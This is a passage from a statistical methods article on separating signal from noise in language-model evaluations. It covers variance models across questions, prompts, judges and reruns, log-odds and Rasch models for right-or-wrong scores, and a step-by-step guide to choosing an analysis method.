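The simulated ratings lead to the same advice. Reruns with one prompt and one grading model agreed at about 0.93, but the signal share was only 0.74 when the ratings had to hold for other prompts and grading models. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while two prompts with two grading models raised it to 0.88 with only four calls. From real agent data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the signal share for ranking models across varied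 tasks from 0.44 to 0.75.

### Total evaluation error

Messing applies generalizability theory to language-model evaluations in a framework called total evaluation error. The framework models each score as a sum of effects for the question, the prompt, the temperature and the model (either the tested model or the judge). The sum also includes interactions between pairs of these, an error for each combination of conditions, and rerun noise. Questions and prompts are random effects, meaning they stand for a larger population. Temperatures and models are fixed effects because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

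The framework assumes that reruns are exchangeable given the other conditions, and that prompts are too. It also assumes that effects add up, with no separate terms for interactions of three or more factors, and that the random effects are independent and average zero.

A design formula then divides each variance by the number of levels that the test averages over. For $n$ questions, $P$ prompts, $J$ judges and $R$ runs, and leaving out two terms for temperature, the variance of the overall average is

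$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_j^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_{qp}^2}{nP}+\frac{\sigma_{qj}^2}{nJ}+\frac{\sigma_{pj}^2}{PJ}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nPJ}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{nPJR}$$

Reruns shrink only the last term, and more questions don't shrink the terms for prompts, judges and their interaction. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs cut the error by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the design with one prompt and one judge.

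Confidence intervals that ignore these terms can miss the truth too often, as Messing found in a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He had three judges grade 4,676 matches under five prompts and treated the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. The usual 95% interval, calculated from only one combination, did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the truth only 78% of the time. Intervals from the full framework contained it at least 95% of the time.

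With more data, the usual interval covered the average across judges and prompts less often because it narrowed around the result for one judge and prompt instead. At 2,000 matches, we would expect 78% coverage if the standard deviation of results across combinations were about 1.25 times the sampling error. With the same standard deviation, coverage would be 94% at 100 matches and 37% at 20,000.

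The framework's intervals can also be too wide when the target is the average over a fixed panel, because they allow for new prompts and judges. In some of Messing's simulations, they covered that average 99% to 100% of the time. In other simulations, which broke the assumptions in several ways, the bias stayed within 9%. The variance estimates depend on which prompts and judges the pilot study included, so Messing recommends using the framework as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule.

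For comparing models, the bigger limitation is that the formula describes the error in an overall average. It includes the average effects of prompts and judges, which cancel in a ranking, but omits a judge's bias toward a particular tested model, which can change the ranking. Ranking models requires treating the tested models as the object of measurement and estimating their interactions with each condition, as in the running example.

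### Models for right-or-wrong answers

The models so far add effects on the scale of the scores. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) can add them on the log-odds scale instead, which suits scores of 0 and 1. NIST used GLMMs in its report AI 800-3 to analyze 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The GLMMs gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, though the fitted model provides some ways to check them.

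NIST also used GLMMs to separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. Accuracy varied more between questions on the table task, while repeated answers to the same question varied more on the logic task. This trade-off is expected because single answers from a model that is right 83% of the time have a total variance of $0.83\times0.17$, or about 0.14, so more variance between questions leaves less within them.

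Another approach adds a term to account for repeated results varying more than they would if the attempts were independent. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek start with a Rasch model, which predicts success rates from ability and difficulty, and let the actual success rate vary around this prediction. This model fitted the results much better on AIME 2025, a math competition, and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. The agents' rankings hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard approaches had substantially understated the uncertainty.

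*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, found a similar improvement and concluded that repeated attempts are correlated. The extra variation may be the familiar interaction between models and questions, which reruns do not reduce, rather than an effect of one attempt on another. For example, a model that has memorized the answer to a hard question will succeed on every attempt, although the Rasch model predicts that it will usually fail.

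### Why variance shares change with the analysis

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each test configuration 30 times, covering 12 models, ten reasoning strategies and six tasks. In the comparison of models, differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% of the variance of single scores, and 26.7% remained unexplained after they accounted for tasks, questions, models and several other factors. For strategies, the figures were 1.2% and 24.8%.

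The run shares cover only changes in a run's average score, so small shares don't mean that rerun noise is small. When a model solves a question on one run and fails it on the next, most of that variation ends up in the unexplained part. Even the 0.6% share may not show that questions in a run share noise. If the shares come from ordinary sums of squares, independent answers to 50 questions per benchmark would produce a share of about 0.5% by chance.

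Potamitis and colleagues also add the factors in a fixed order, with token count last. The order matters when factors overlap. Suppose question difficulty and token count each explain 30% of the variance alone but only 40% together. Whichever is added first is credited with 30%, and the other with 10%. The token shares of 0.8% for models and 5.7% for strategies therefore show only what token count adds after all the other factors.

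The scale can matter even more. For SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Hardy and colleagues divided up the same 0/1 scores in two ways:

| Source | Share on the score scale | Share on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 23.5% | 76.6% |
| Models | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Unexplained | 58.4% | 15.0% |

Every model scored below 10% on SciCode. At such low scores, questions with success rates of 0.1% and 5% differ by only about 5 percentage points but by 4 units of log-odds, so question difficulty seems far more important on the log-odds scale.

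For claims about average scores, unexplained noise on the score scale is real because it changes the score when someone reruns the test, although Hardy and colleagues argue that this scale overstates it. The log-odds scale is more useful for predicting how models would compare on easier or harder questions. In Messing's much less extreme MMLU data, switching to log-odds raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 6.1%.

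Shares of variance can also change when researchers add another variable. In their study of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues attributed 4.2% of the variance to differences in model architecture. That share rose to 6.3% when they allowed for model size.

### Exchangeable conditions

Variance models also require the sampled conditions to be exchangeable. Dividing a variance by five is correct only if the five templates behave like independent draws from the population of interest.

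Suppose four of the five templates are near copies with the same effect on each model. The template effect then contributes $(0.8^2+0.2^2)\times0.0004$, or 0.00027, to the noise level instead of 0.00008. The analysis would estimate the model-by-template variance as 0.00016 instead of 0.0004, and the capability variance as 0.00274 instead of 0.0025. The opposite mistake is to include a template that changes the task, such as the one that left out Messing's answer-format instruction.

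Related models cause a similar problem, because a standard variance model treats models as independent. Adding a term for model families can help if there are enough families. A single template variance also averages over all the models, so if some are much more sensitive to wording than others, an error bar based on it will be too narrow for the sensitive models and too wide for the rest.

Variance models can be hard to fit to sparse data. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models across many languages, reports that standard mixed-model software often fails to converge on sparse tables. It uses Bayesian models instead, which combine the data with prior assumptions about how large each variance is likely to be. These models give an answer even when the data contain little information. In four versions of Hardy and colleagues' analysis of GAIA, an agent benchmark tested with only two harnesses,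 the harness's estimated share of the variance ranged from 3% to 47%. If we fitted a Bayesian model to a table with a single template, the split of 0.0029 between capability and the template effect would depend entirely on the prior.

| | Shuffle | Analysis of variance or REML | Log-odds model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The shuffle preserves the noise level | Effects add, and conditions are exchangeable | Effects add on the log-odds scale, usually with normal distributions |
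| Data | Complete table, with several blocks if blocks share noise | Several levels of each condition; REML allows gaps | Same as REML |
| Few prompts or harnesses | Block shuffle is unstable, and impossible with one block | Some variances are very imprecise, and REML may put them at zero | Same, and Bayesian results may depend on the prior |
| 0/1 scores | No special treatment needed | Estimates work for complete tables, but intervals are approximate | Handles scores near 0 or 1, but shares refer to log-odds |

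None of these methods can compensate for having few models. With 20 unrelated models and normally distributed capabilities, the estimated capability variance has a standard error of about 32%, even with unlimited questions and templates.

### Choosing a method

The choice can usually be made from the test design, before looking at the scores:

1. Decide which questions, prompts, judges and harnesses the result should apply to. If everyone will use the same prompt, its effect on each model is part of capability.
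2. For every other condition, check that each model was tested under at least two versions of it. If there was only one, collect more data or limit the claim to that version. Neither a shuffle nor a variance model can fill this gap.
3. If the table is complete and the only noise is independent from question to question, average any reruns and use the within-question shuffle. Cronbach's alpha gives the same signal share without any actual shuffling.
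4. If the noise is shared within separate blocks of questions, such as reading passages, and the blocks are a sample from a larger population, use the block shuffle. With fewer than about five blocks, expect a very uncertain answer.
5. If the same questions appear under several prompts, judges or harnesses, use a variance model. Analysis of variance is enough for a complete design. Use REML if some scores are missing, as long as models still overlap across conditions. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, compare the result with a log-odds model.
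6. If each model has its own harness or judge, rank the complete systems, or run some of the models under shared conditions before trying to separate the effects.
7. Before relying on a variance model, leave out one condition at a time and refit it. Then simulate scores with known variances and the same gaps as the real table, and check that the method recovers them. If the ranking or its error bars depend on a single prompt or judge, add more of them.
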